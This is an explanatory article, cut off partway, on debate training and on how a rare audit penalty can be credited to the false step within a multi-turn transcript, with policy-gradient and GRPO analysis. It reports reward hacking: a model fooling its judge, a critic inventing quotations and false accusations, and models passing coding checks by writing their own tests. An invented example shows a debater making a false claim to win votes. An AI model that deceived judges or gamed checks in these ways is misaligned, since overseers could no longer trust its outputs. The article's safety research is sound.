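# Assigning an Audit Penalty to the Flawed Step in a Multi-Turn Debate

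## Debate training and the audit penalty

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers are hard to check. Two copies of a language model argue about an answer in front of a judge, which is either a person or a weaker model. The judge's decision supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that scored well. The method depends on the idea that a judge who could not find a mistake alone can often recognise it once an opponent points it out.

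Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the debate game in 2018. In OpenAI's demonstration, two debaters saw a whole picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge, a small classifier, had to name the digit from six pixels. The picture stood for information too large for a person to take in, and each pixel stood for one point in an argument. Later work used language models. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), each debater wrote an opening speech and then a reply, and the judge received all four speeches as one transcript, the full visible text of the debate.

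Debate is appealing partly because it takes less work than a complete check of an answer, as UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argued in a 2025 sketch of a safety argument. A complete check would put every possible line of argument and counterargument before a judge, which is infeasible. A debate follows a single line. If both debaters play well, the side that wins would probably also have won the complete check, much as one game of Go gives evidence about which player is stronger. The institute says the main known way for this to fail is through obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the wrong step.

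### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a large test of debate as a training method. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics questions. The model plays two roles, using the same weights with different prompts. As Alice, it reads a question, reasons in private and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer. As Bob, it reads Alice's solution and writes a critique. In a longer variant, Alice then writes a rebuttal.

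The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the team kept frozen throughout training. It reads the visible exchange and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The team samples this decision eight times. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in Alice's favour, and Bob receives 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the variant with a rebuttal, both of Alice's turns earn the same r, but each training question is used to train only one turn, picked at random. The team had the correct answers, but in the debate runs used them only to measure the effects of training.

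Without Bob, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is called reward hacking. With Bob, accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near that peak as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers.

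The debates were less impressive than the accuracy figures. Bob used bold type and capital letters, and when the team weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. In early runs without a word limit on critiques, Bob's turns grew long and Bob won on almost every question. The team stabilized training by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though this left Bob little room to explain a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two members of the team, acknowledge some of these problems in a blog post that shares the paper's title. They plan to keep only Alice's first turn when the model is deployed, so they consider the method to be working correctly even if Bob lies, as long as Alice's first turn is right.

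The reward for Alice's first turn depends on everything the judge reads afterwards. If a false statement in a rebuttal persuades the judge, training reinforces the first turn as well, whether or not its solution was good. The judge in the DeepMind experiment also votes on the final answer, not the reasoning, so a false claim in a winning argument lowers Alice's reward only if it loses her votes.

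### Why a developer might add audits

An obvious fix is to audit some debates, which means having people or tools with much more time than the judge examine their transcripts carefully. A developer cannot audit every debate, since any check quick enough to run on all of them would simply replace the judge. The same constraint appears in ordinary reinforcement learning on code, where quick tests are easy to run and thorough ones are not. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and how to allocate a limited number of thorough checks.

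The classical answer to scarce enforcement comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the size of the punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this reasoning to a model that answers questions (the solver) and a second model that decides whether to have an answer checked (the auditor). In the simplest version of their model, the solver receives a reward r_A if an audit clears the response or if no audit takes place, and a lower reward r_M if an audit finds misbehaviour. Misbehaving also brings some extra gain, Ω, such as the reward for a persuasive wrong answer. With p as the probability of an audit, the solver's margin in favour of behaving well is

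p × (r_A − r_M) − Ω

When the margin is positive, good behaviour earns more on average. Rare audits are attractive because the first term is the audit rate multiplied by the gap between the two rewards. A developer who halves the number of audits and doubles the gap keeps the same margin and halves the cost of checking.

Agarwal and colleagues train the auditor as well as the solver. In their model, the auditor has little reason to check a solver that behaves well, so the behaviour of the two never becomes stable. The researchers respond by changing the rewards during training, and on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters this cut hallucinations on programming problems by as much as 52% against their best baseline. A developer who audits debates at random, at a fixed rate, avoids the instability. Agarwal and colleagues stress that by an incentive they mean only that the training signal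 raises the probability of some behaviour, and they do not assume that the model reasons about its odds. The same caution applies to fixed-rate audits. A human tax evader who hears of a large fine can work out which line of the return caused it, but a model in training only receives a number, and the training rule changes the probabilities of the text that came before it.

### One verdict for the whole transcript

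An audit verdict usually covers the whole transcript. Sometimes the auditor can't be more specific, because checking the final answer against a trusted source can show that Alice was wrong without showing where. At other times the auditor has found the exact sentence, but that information is lost because the usual training set-up accepts only one reward for each sample of text. In either case the debater receives a transcript-level penalty, a single negative reward for everything it wrote.

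A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token before picking one. Training acts on these tokens. A turn is one uninterrupted contribution by one side, often hundreds of tokens long. A step is a single claim or inference inside a turn, small enough for someone to judge true or false. The audit penalizes a whole transcript, so the training method must assign that penalty to the tokens of the flawed step.

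This is a version of the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky stated in 1961 as the problem of dividing credit or blame for a won or lost chess game among the vast number of internal decisions a machine made while playing it. Minsky also considered dividing the credit equally, but he thought this adequate only if the decisions were sufficiently independent of one another, which the sentences of an argument are not.

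### Alice and Bob

The following invented example illustrates the quantities, and later sections return to it. Alice and Bob debate whether a function in a computer program works for every input. Alice says it does. They take six turns of 400 tokens each.

| Turn | Speaker | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Walks through the function line by line and concludes that it is correct |
| 2 | Bob | Objects that an empty list would cause a division by zero |
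| 3 | Alice | Replies, and includes a false claim 30 tokens long |
| 4 | Bob | Presses the objection |
| 5 | Alice | Answers and restates the conclusion |
| 6 | Bob | Closes |

In turn 3, a debater falsely claims that the surrounding program removes empty lists before it calls the function. The judge cannot read that program in the time available, but an auditor can.

The false claim takes up 30 of Alice's 1,200 tokens, or 2.5%. The other 1,170 contain nothing false, though some may depend on the claim. For instance, turn 5 may restate the claim's conclusion, but Alice finished turn 1 before Bob raised the objection.

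The developer audits one transcript in 50, chosen at random, and subtracts 50 from Alice's reward if the audit finds a false claim. If an audit always finds a false claim when there is one, a transcript with a false claim lowers Alice's reward by 50 × 1/50 = 1 on average. Bob's reward stays at 1 − r, and the penalty does not apply to Bob's tokens.

Suppose the false claim raises Alice's votes from the judge from four out of eight to six. Her reward rises from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain of 0.25, but the average penalty is 1, so by the formula above she does better by 0.75 on average if she leaves the claim out. The developer could reduce audits to one transcript in 200 before the average penalty fell to the size of the gain. If the audits instead missed half of all false claims, the average penalty would still be 0.5. Since r never exceeds 1, no false claim can gain Alice more than the average penalty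 takes away.

However, the average over many transcripts differs from the result in any single one. Of 50 debates in which Alice makes this claim and wins six votes, about 49 end with a reward of 0.75, which is better than she would have earned without the claim. About one ends with 0.75 − 50 = −49.25. Nearly all of the training signal against the claim comes from that one transcript, as a single reward assigned to 1,200 tokens.

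### What experiments have tested

As of early October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained debaters with audit penalties and assigned those penalties to individual steps. The closest work audits single responses, with no opponent and no further turns. It is relevant to whether audits during training change behaviour at all and how often they are needed.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a small test in which a half-billion-parameter model replaced digits in a sequence according to given rules. The automatic check covered only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint to a wrong answer that would pass this check. Auditing all, half or a quarter of the accepted responses raised the share of correct answers and lowered the share of cheating ones in each case. Even the lowest audit rate is more than twelve times the rate in the Alice and Bob example.

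Li and colleagues worked with programming problems on which a model could pass by supplying its own test function. A pass earned a reward of 3.5, and a response that an audit exposed as a cheat received −2.5 for the whole response. When they audited a random third of the passing responses, 46% to 56% of responses late in training were still cheats. When they kept the same penalty but started the audits with the problems on which the fewest of the model's attempts had passed, cheating fell to near zero within about ten training steps, with about half as many audits. The difference comes from how their training method compares attempts at the same problem, and it shows that the product of audit rate and penalty is not enough to predict how well audits will reduce cheating.

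Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) test that product most directly in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a model against a learned scorer. In an audit, they replaced its score with that of two stronger scorers and penalized the response for the amount by which the weaker score exceeded the stronger one, beyond a tolerance. They compared three settings, auditing 2%, 5% and 20% of responses with penalty multipliers of 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so that rate times multiplier was always 1. The first setting matches the numbers in the Alice and Bob example, but Wang and colleagues multiply 50 by the size of the excess, while Alice's penalty is a flat 50.

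By Becker's reasoning, the three settings should deter equally, but they did not. Separate judge models compared the trained model's responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning and preferred the new ones 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with the rare, severe audits and 71.4% with the frequent, mild ones. The rare audits did halve the share of the cheap scorer's gains that the strong scorers did not confirm, from 0.41 to 0.20, but this hardly affected the judges' preferences.

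Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in the training signal. They measured how far the worst response in training scored below expectation, which determines how strongly an update reduces that response's probability. The figure was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 when 20% of responses were audited and −28.7 when 2% were, so under rare audits a few penalized responses dominated each update. They ran each setting three times on a model with about 1.7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may well differ in larger models. They also did not test text as long as a debate, where one penalty would apply to several turns.

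## How one penalty changes the probability of every token

The noise that Wang and colleagues measured under rare audits comes from the policy gradient, the rule that turns a reward into a change in a model's parameters. A language model's policy is its set of next-token probabilities. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule for a model that writes one response, and the rule needs only a small addition to cover a debate.

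### From one reward to 1,200 pushes

Let τ stand for a transcript, p(τ) for the probability that a debate produces it, and R(τ) for Alice's reward. Training tries to raise J, her average reward, which is the sum of p(τ) × R(τ) over every possible transcript. For this it needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so the developer has to estimate the gradient from sampled debates. A rule of calculus, ∇p = p × ∇log p, makes that possible, because it turns the gradient into an average over transcripts:

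∇J = average of R(τ) × ∇log p(τ)

The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Bob's tokens and the judge's votes contribute terms too, but Alice's update treats them as part of her surroundings and ignores them. Where Alice and Bob share weights, as in the DeepMind experiment, leaving Bob's tokens out is a reasonable choice, since they earn a reward of their own. Each sampled debate then changes the parameters in proportion to

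(R − b) × Σ ∇log π(a | s)

The sum runs over Alice's tokens, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to token a after the text s. The baseline b is the reward expected before the debate starts. The advantage, R − b, measures how much better or worse the debate went than expected.

The advantage multiplies the whole sum, so it is the same for every token. Suppose Alice makes her false claim in half of her debates on the question about the program. Her average reward is then 0.125, and with that as the baseline, the debates divide as follows.

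| Debate | Share of debates | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 50% | 0.50 | +0.375 |
| False claim, no audit | 49% | 0.75 | +0.625 |
| False claim, audit | 1% | −49.25 | −49.375 |

In the audited debate, the multiplier is −49.375 for the 30 false tokens and for the 1,170 others, including every token in turn 1. In the 49% of debates that are not audited, the update pushes up the probability of the false claim more than it pushes up the probability of honest debates.

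The same multiplier changes the probabilities of some tokens more than others. The direct effect on a token's own score inside the model is the multiplier times one minus the token's probability. The score of a token that the model was 99% sure of hardly moves, while the score of a token it gave a 20% chance moves eighty times as much. The penalty therefore has the most effect where Alice had several plausible options, such as in how to open a turn or which line of reply to take, and those choices may have nothing to do with the false claim.

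### Why blame on innocent tokens averages out

Suppose that at one point in turn 1 Alice writes "so" 80% of the time and "therefore" 20% of the time, and that the choice has no effect on anything later. When a transcript is penalized, the word she wrote is pushed down by one minus its probability. This happens to "so" four times as often as to "therefore", but each push is only a quarter as large. Penalizing "therefore" also pushes "so" up, because the probabilities must add up to one. Over many debates, the downward and upward pushes on "so" cancel, since 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

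The same cancellation holds for any token, however many alternatives it has. The probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and a reward that doesn't depend on which token Alice picks adds nothing to the gradient on average. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, calls this the expected grad-log-prob lemma. A baseline is the same whichever token comes next, so subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient either.

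The transcript-level penalty is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Averaged over the table above, debates with the false claim have an advantage of −0.375 and debates without it have an advantage of +0.375. The gap of 0.75 is what Alice loses on average by making the claim. If a developer could sample unlimited debates before each update, the false claim would become less likely, and the probability of any token that had no influence on the reward would not change.

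### Why rare audits make the averaging slow

The developer has to set the penalty at c/p to keep the average penalty at c while auditing a share p of debates. William Saunders proposed the same rule for training AI systems in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. One of his examples is an overseer who must discourage plagiarism but can read only a small part of the library. His argument assumes that the system being trained can correctly model how its rewards work, whereas a policy gradient can estimate the average penalty only from samples.

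In a debate with the false claim, the penalty is c/p with probability p and zero otherwise. Its mean is c, and its variance, which measures how widely single debates scatter around the mean, is

p × (c/p)² − c² = c² × (1/p − 1)

With c = 1, auditing every debate gives the penalty a variance of 0. Auditing one debate in five gives 4, one in 20 gives 19, one in 50 gives 49, and one in 200 gives 199. The judge's reward is a share of votes between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. At Alice's audit rate of one in 50, the penalty therefore adds roughly 200 times as much variance as the judge's reward can.

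Suppose the developer wants to measure the average penalty to within about 10%, taking one standard error as the margin. At an audit rate of one in 50, this takes 4,900 debates that contain the claim, with 98 of them audited. At one in five, it takes 400 debates, with 80 audited. Both cases need a similar number of audits that catch the false claim, so the precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many false claims the auditors find. Halving the audit rate while doubling the penalty therefore roughly doubles the number of debates needed.

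For a token with no influence on the reward, the entire update is noise. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, shows that the variance of a single update grows with the size of the reward and the size of the gradient of the log probability, so a penalty of 50 is noisy even for one token. Alice has 1,170 tokens outside the false claim. If each is about as noisy as a token in the claim, together they contribute 39 times as much noise as the claim's 30 tokens. For single responses, *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) similarly splits a token's update into the token's own contribution and the contributions of all the others, and shows that the second part can vary far more than the first when the text is long.

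Reinforcement learning researchers met a related difficulty before they trained language models this way. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet and André, 2021) describes an agent choosing a partner to cooperate with when most partners are not interested, so that an episode holds at most one reward. As useful encounters became rarer, the policy gradient method had less to learn from and had difficulty finding a good policy, whereas an evolutionary search that compared whole policies was unaffected. A debater faces a rare penalty instead of a rare reward, which is worse in one respect, because the debater is usually rewarded for the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

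Real training also uses a limited number of debates. If a developer updates the model after every 100 debates on this question, about 36% of updates contain no caught claim and make Alice more likely to make the claim. The others usually contain one or two transcripts with a multiplier near −50. The blame on "so" and "therefore" cancels only if both words keep appearing at their old rates, but the first large penalty changes the model and therefore those rates in later debates. A large penalty can also lower the probability of good responses that resemble the penalized one, an effect called likelihood displacement.

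### Text before and after the false claim

Alice's later tokens cannot change a reward she has already received, so by the lemma above, crediting them with that reward adds nothing to the policy gradient on average. OpenAI's tutorial describes such terms as having "zero mean, but nonzero variance". Dropping them introduces no bias and gives the reward-to-go version of the policy gradient, which credits each token only with the rewards that come after it.

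Applied literally, the rule doesn't help here, because the audit takes place after the debate, so the penalty follows every token Alice wrote. The developer has to treat the penalty as arriving when she completes the false claim. This is legitimate as long as nothing she writes afterwards can change whether an audit happens or what it finds. Random selection ensures that her later text can't affect whether an audit happens. But that text can still affect the penalty if the developer waives it when Alice withdraws the claim, or if a later turn can mislead the auditor. In either case, the penalty must still count against her later text.

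Suppose the false claim occupies tokens 201 to 230 of turn 3. The developer can remove the penalty from the remaining 170 tokens of that turn and all 400 tokens of turn 5, leaving those tokens with only the judge's reward. The penalty then falls on 630 tokens, and the false tokens make up 4.8% of them, up from 2.5%. This requires an auditor to identify where the claim ends, and any further false claim in turn 5 needs its own penalty.

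Text before the claim cannot be removed in the same way, because transcripts that contain the false claim tend to contain whatever made it likely. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, which contains the full proof, gives the example of a person who each morning either goes jogging or goes to work early, with even odds. The night before, the chance of a jog is one half. Once we know that the person went to work early, it is zero, because knowing the outcome changes the odds of the choice that led to it.

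For instance, Alice might open 80% of her debates by walking through the function line by line and the other 20% by listing the inputs the function could receive. If the walk-through leaves her with no ready answer to Bob, she might make the false claim in 60% of those debates, compared with 10% of the others. The average penalty is then 0.6 after the walk-through and 0.1 after the list. An unbiased gradient includes that difference, which a developer removes by exempting turn 1 from the penalty.

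The developer may not want this difference. Even if every line of the walk-through is accurate, the gradient will make walk-throughs rarer, because Alice's tend to end in a false claim. An unbiased gradient follows the average reward, which doesn't guarantee that only false statements become less likely.

### Learned baselines and GRPO

So far, the baseline b has been a single number for the whole debate. A baseline that changes as the text grows is more informative. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, uses a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far. A token's credit is then the change in this prediction when the token is added.

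A perfect critic would do much of what the developer wants. Suppose that the opening makes no difference, so the prediction stays at 0.125 through turn 1. If Alice then makes the false claim, the prediction falls to −0.25, the average reward of a debate with the claim, and if she replies honestly, it rises to 0.50. The claim gets −0.375 and turn 1 gets 0. In the simplest version of this scheme, the randomness of the audit affects only her final token, which receives −49 after an audit and +1 otherwise. The variance is still 49, but only for one token out of 1,200. In practice, developers use generalized advantage estimation, which has a setting that moves between this version and one that compares the prediction at every token with the final reward.

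Real critics fall well short of this, and any error in the critic's predictions becomes a bias in the credit. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on mathematics problems and found that they barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. The task is harder in a debate, because the critic would have to recognise a false claim about a program that isn't in the transcript, and the penalty for such a claim appears in only one of every 50 debates. It can probably learn only that certain kinds of claim tend to lead to bad outcomes. Trained predictors can also divide a penalty after the fact, but they face the same difficulty.

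Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the critic, which has to be about as large as the model it assists. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that when the only reward comes at the end, every token in a response gets the same advantage. The group average estimates the expected reward at the prompt, before the model has written anything, and GRPO has no estimate for any later point. The advantage therefore shows that one response was worse than the others in its group, but not which part of it was worse.

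Mishra and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics using groups of two, four and eight responses. At every group size, the gradients of the responses in a group pointed in only about two independent directions, so larger groups refined the update without adding new kinds of change. Mishra and colleagues argue that GRPO suits multi-turn tasks poorly. When every turn has a reward, GRPO credits each turn with rewards from earlier turns, which they say creates a bias that grows with each turn. But this error depends only on text already written, so by the lemma it adds noise to the update without changing its average.

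GRPO's standard form, which Shen and colleagues describe, weakens rare audits more by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Take a group of eight debates on Alice's question, four of them with the false claim. In about twelve groups out of 13, no audit catches anything, so honest debates get a reward of 0.50 and debates with the false claim get 0.75. The division turns these into advantages of −1 and +1. In the remaining groups, one claim is usually caught. That debate gets −2.65, the other three with the same false claim get +0.39, and the honest debates get +0.37. Averaged over all groups, debates with the false claim receive an advantage of about +0.9, so training makes the claim more likely even though it lowers Alice's reward by 0.75 on average.

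Raising the penalty would not help, because the lowest advantage a single response can receive in a group of eight is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 50 or 500. This limit may help explain why random audits did so little in the programming experiments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, whose training method also compares attempts at the same problem. A developer can avoid the limit by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the penalty at its full size but also keeps its variance.

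Other parts of the standard methods also weaken the claim that the gradient estimate is unbiased. PPO and GRPO reuse each batch of text for several updates, and they clip the objective so that once a token's probability has fallen by a set fraction, further updates on that batch stop pushing it down. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) points out that clipping biases the estimate because it discards part of the gradient. Clipping discards little for most rewards, but a penalty 50 times the size of an ordinary reward is much more likely to reach the limit, which reduces the deterrent effect that depends on the penalty's size.

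### The case for leaving the penalty on the transcript

Still, a developer has good reasons to keep one penalty per transcript. The method is unbiased in its basic form, doesn't require a judgment about which step was at fault, and works with audits that can only check the final answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey of agents that search the web and write reports, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that training on outcomes needs only a question, a reference answer and a reliable way to compare the agent's answer with the reference. Scoring each step would require a person or model to supply the scores.

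Step scores can also be exploited. If a model's credit is the sum of its step scores, it can raise the total by adding safe steps that contribute nothing to the answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, describes PURE, a method designed to address this problem by valuing each point in a solution by the worst step still to come. Under a summed score, Alice could outweigh her false claim by surrounding it with true but trivial statements, while a single penalty of 50 gives her no credit for the padding. Padding can still weaken the training signal. The standard GRPO objective averages over the tokens in a response, so doubling the length of Alice's turns halves the push against each token of the claim.

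The best evidence for outcome-only rewards is the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, which learned to solve hard mathematics problems through GRPO with rewards for correct final answers. Zhang reports that its responses average about 23,000 tokens on a 2025 competition exam, some nineteen times the length of Alice's three turns. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a model's solutions hardly change its chance of success. Rewarding the irrelevant steps along with the important ones may therefore do little harm, provided there are enough samples. They also suggest that methods without a critic compare well because the critics they replaced were so poor.

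According to Zhang, the case for a single penalty weakens as transcripts grow. A typical response in mathematical training runs from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000. Agents that use tools take from ten to over 100 turns and often produce between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens. In one software engineering set-up, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. At that length, one wrong tool call in turn 3 causes dozens of correct actions to receive the same penalty. Zhang cites work in which PPO with a single reward per episode failed to learn good multi-turn behaviour, and other work in which agents began repeating themselves. Zhang estimates that the signal for each action is about 100 times weaker at 100 turns, but this is a rough scaling argument rather than a measurement.

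Alice's debate is only 1,200 tokens long, well within the range where outcome-only training succeeds. But DeepSeek could check every answer, and a reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, whereas the audit penalty has a variance of 49. The success of reasoning models is therefore good evidence that training can handle a transcript of this length, but weak evidence that it can handle a penalty this rare.

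Giving some tokens more credit than others can help even when every outcome is checked. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the sign and average of each response's GRPO advantage but gave more weight to tokens where the update agreed with the direction that would raise a frozen reward model's score. This beat plain GRPO in all four settings tested, across two model families. The method relies on a reward model that responds to the right tokens, and the judge in Alice's debate would not do so because it cannot read the surrounding program.

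## How blame spreads from a false claim to a style of argument

A style of argument is a recurring way of arguing, such as writing out a long derivation, conceding points or citing sources. Any style can contain true or false claims, so a developer who penalizes a false claim usually wants to keep the style. The penalty can still make the style rarer in three ways. The few transcripts that fail an audit may share the style by chance. The model uses similar internal representations for similar text, so an update against one argument also affects others that resemble it. Finally, arguments in a style with many checkable claims fail more audits than arguments in a style with few, even if every penalty is applied to exactly the right words.

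### Chance

Suppose Alice begins half of her turn 3 replies with "Granted" and a small concession to Bob, and the other half with a flat denial. Her choice of opening doesn't affect the judge's votes or whether she later makes the false claim. As before, she makes the claim in half of her debates and the developer audits one debate in 50, so about one debate in 100 fails an audit. After 300 debates, the developer has about three failed transcripts, and each had an even chance of containing the concession.

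| Failed transcripts with the concession | Probability | Net push on the score of "Granted" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 12.5% | −74 |
| 2 of 3 | 37.5% | −25 |
| 1 of 3 | 37.5% | +25 |
| 0 of 3 | 12.5% | +74 |

Each failed transcript with the concession lowers the score of "Granted" by 49.375 × 0.5, or about 25, and each one with the denial raises it by the same amount. The small advantages of the other 297 debates mostly cancel, typically adding or subtracting about 4 in total. None of the rows is zero, so three failed audits always move Alice towards or away from conceding.

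A debater makes many such choices. If Alice makes 20 of them independently, each with even odds, there is a 93% chance that at least one option she could have avoided appears in all three failed transcripts, even if the developer tracks only one option per choice. With ten failed transcripts, which take about 1,000 debates to collect, the chance is about 2%.

Later training does not reliably undo the damage. The average gradient for such a choice is zero however often Alice concedes, so it doesn't pull her back towards conceding half the time, and random updates accumulate. But some training methods penalize the model for drifting from its original probabilities, which would pull her in the right direction.

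*ANCORA* (2026), a method in which a model learns partly from questions it writes itself, includes a theoretical analysis of a similar problem in GRPO. GRPO concentrates its downward push on the few invalid outputs that the model sampled, whereas an ideal update would spread it thinly over all invalid outputs. Over many updates, the model learns to avoid those particular outputs rather than invalid outputs in general. According to the analysis, this also lowers the probability of correct outputs that resemble the sampled invalid ones.

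### Shared representations

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and computes the probability of each possible next token from it. Texts with similar styles of argument tend to produce similar hidden states. If a training update makes a token less likely after one text, it usually makes that token less likely after similar texts too.

Researchers first studied the resulting likelihood displacement in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Lowering the probability of the rejected response sometimes lowered that of the preferred one too. *ACPO* (2026) attributes this to tokens the two responses share. It introduces a training method for models that handle images and text, which limits the effect by weakening the training pressure against the rejected response.

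Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for the same effect in GRPO. They used three small models on competition mathematics and sampled eight responses to each question, keeping only questions with both correct and incorrect responses. For each question they started from the original model, made a single GRPO update and measured how much the probability of the correct responses had changed. Some correct responses barely became more likely, and on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, a substantial share became less likely.

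To test whether the penalties were responsible, they repeated the update with every negative advantage set to zero. The correct responses then gained much more, several times more on many questions. Under ordinary GRPO, gains were smallest on questions where a wrong response was nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format.

They explain this with a theorem. Each token in a correct response is paired with every token in the wrong responses. For each pair, the similarity of the two hidden states is multiplied by a weight for how similar the model's prediction errors were at those points. The products are added up, and a matching total for pairs of correct responses is subtracted. The larger the result, the less an update raises the probability of the correct response, and the probability may fall.

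The proof assumes hidden states can take any value, which simplifies how real networks work, so Deng and colleagues also tested the prediction. They ranked questions once by the theorem's quantity and once by the measured change in probability. On the DeepSeek model, the two top tens shared five questions, where random ranking would give fewer than two. On a Qwen model trained for mathematics, they shared six.

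An exact policy gradient would account for these side effects because it is computed from the shared parameters. Real updates use few samples and steps of a fixed size, so the side effects can lower even the average reward.

Alice's failed transcripts fit the pattern that Deng and colleagues found. An honest debate and a debate with the false claim may share turn 1 word for word and differ mainly in 30 tokens of turn 3. If the hidden states depend on the style of argument as well as the facts, a penalty on a careful walk-through with one false claim will also make honest walk-throughs less likely. This effect on honest walk-throughs is an inference, because the experiment measured the probability of correct responses, not of styles.

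### How positive advantages limit the damage

In a GRPO group, the successful responses counteract a misplaced penalty. *TTPO* (2026), a method that trains a model while it is in use, applies the GRPO loss only to wrong responses and so loses this protection. To compensate, it penalizes only the half of the tokens rated most suspicious, mainly those to which the model gave a low probability. That rule might miss Alice's false claim, because she makes it in half of her debates, so the model doesn't give it a low probability.

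The choice of baseline also affects how much of the penalty falls on turn 1. Suppose eight debates share the same turn 1, four of them contain the false claim, and an audit catches one. If the developer subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, the failed debate gets an advantage of −43.6 and the other seven total +43.6, so the updates to the tokens of turn 1 cancel exactly. With a fixed baseline of 0.125, the failed debate gets −49.4 and the other seven total only +3.4, so nearly the whole penalty falls on turn 1. With a fixed baseline, the updates balance out only over about 100 debates.

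The cancellation is less exact in real training. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied GRPO on agents that answer questions by searching in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*. Every response began its reasoning with the same marker, and tokens related to this marker were among those that clipping affected most. Because good and bad responses both contained the marker, it received large, conflicting updates. When Wu and colleagues supplied the marker themselves and stopped training on it, the average score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 49.2 to 52.6 out of 100.

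### Sparing some tokens

Removing penalties isn't a good solution. Deng and colleagues trained the Qwen mathematics model with only positive advantages, and it averaged 39.8% over five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. The evidence for this 1.3-point loss is thin, because the tests count equally and one has only 30 problems. A single problem on that test changes the average by about half that much.

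Their alternative, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), uses the quantities from the theorem to estimate how much penalizing each token in a wrong response would harm the correct responses in the same group. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, NTHR shrinks the penalty on that token. In one example, a model had to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong response listed the primes correctly but left 29 off its list of odd numbers, and answered eight instead of nine. The tokens NTHR flagged were in sound parts of the reasoning, including words such as "prime" and "intersection".

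In the single-update experiment, NTHR raised the gains of correct responses on all three models, while sparing an equal number of random tokens helped much less. The table gives the average scores after full training.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33.9% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 41.1% | 41.9% |
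| Qwen2.5-Math, trained on harder problems | 37.8% | 39.6% |

NTHR came out ahead every time, but the individual gains are fragile. The largest, on the 3-billion-parameter model, came almost entirely from five more correct answers on a 40-question test. On the two largest tests, with 500 and 674 problems, the same model scored slightly worse with NTHR. The probability measurements are therefore better evidence for likelihood displacement than the final scores are.

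NTHR would also be hard to apply to rare audits, because it needs to know which responses are correct. For example, in a group of eight debates where one failed an audit, the other seven would have positive advantages even if three of them contained the same false claim. NTHR would treat all seven as good examples, and because the claim's tokens resemble tokens in those three, it might protect the claim itself from the penalty. A developer could restrict the comparison to transcripts that passed an audit, but with one audit per 50 debates, few groups would contain such a transcript.

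### Collapse in search agents

Search agents are more like debaters than single-answer models are, because they act over several turns and usually receive one reward at the end. Each turn, the agent either queries a search engine or gives its final answer. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search agents trained with GRPO in its experiments eventually began to write nonsense.

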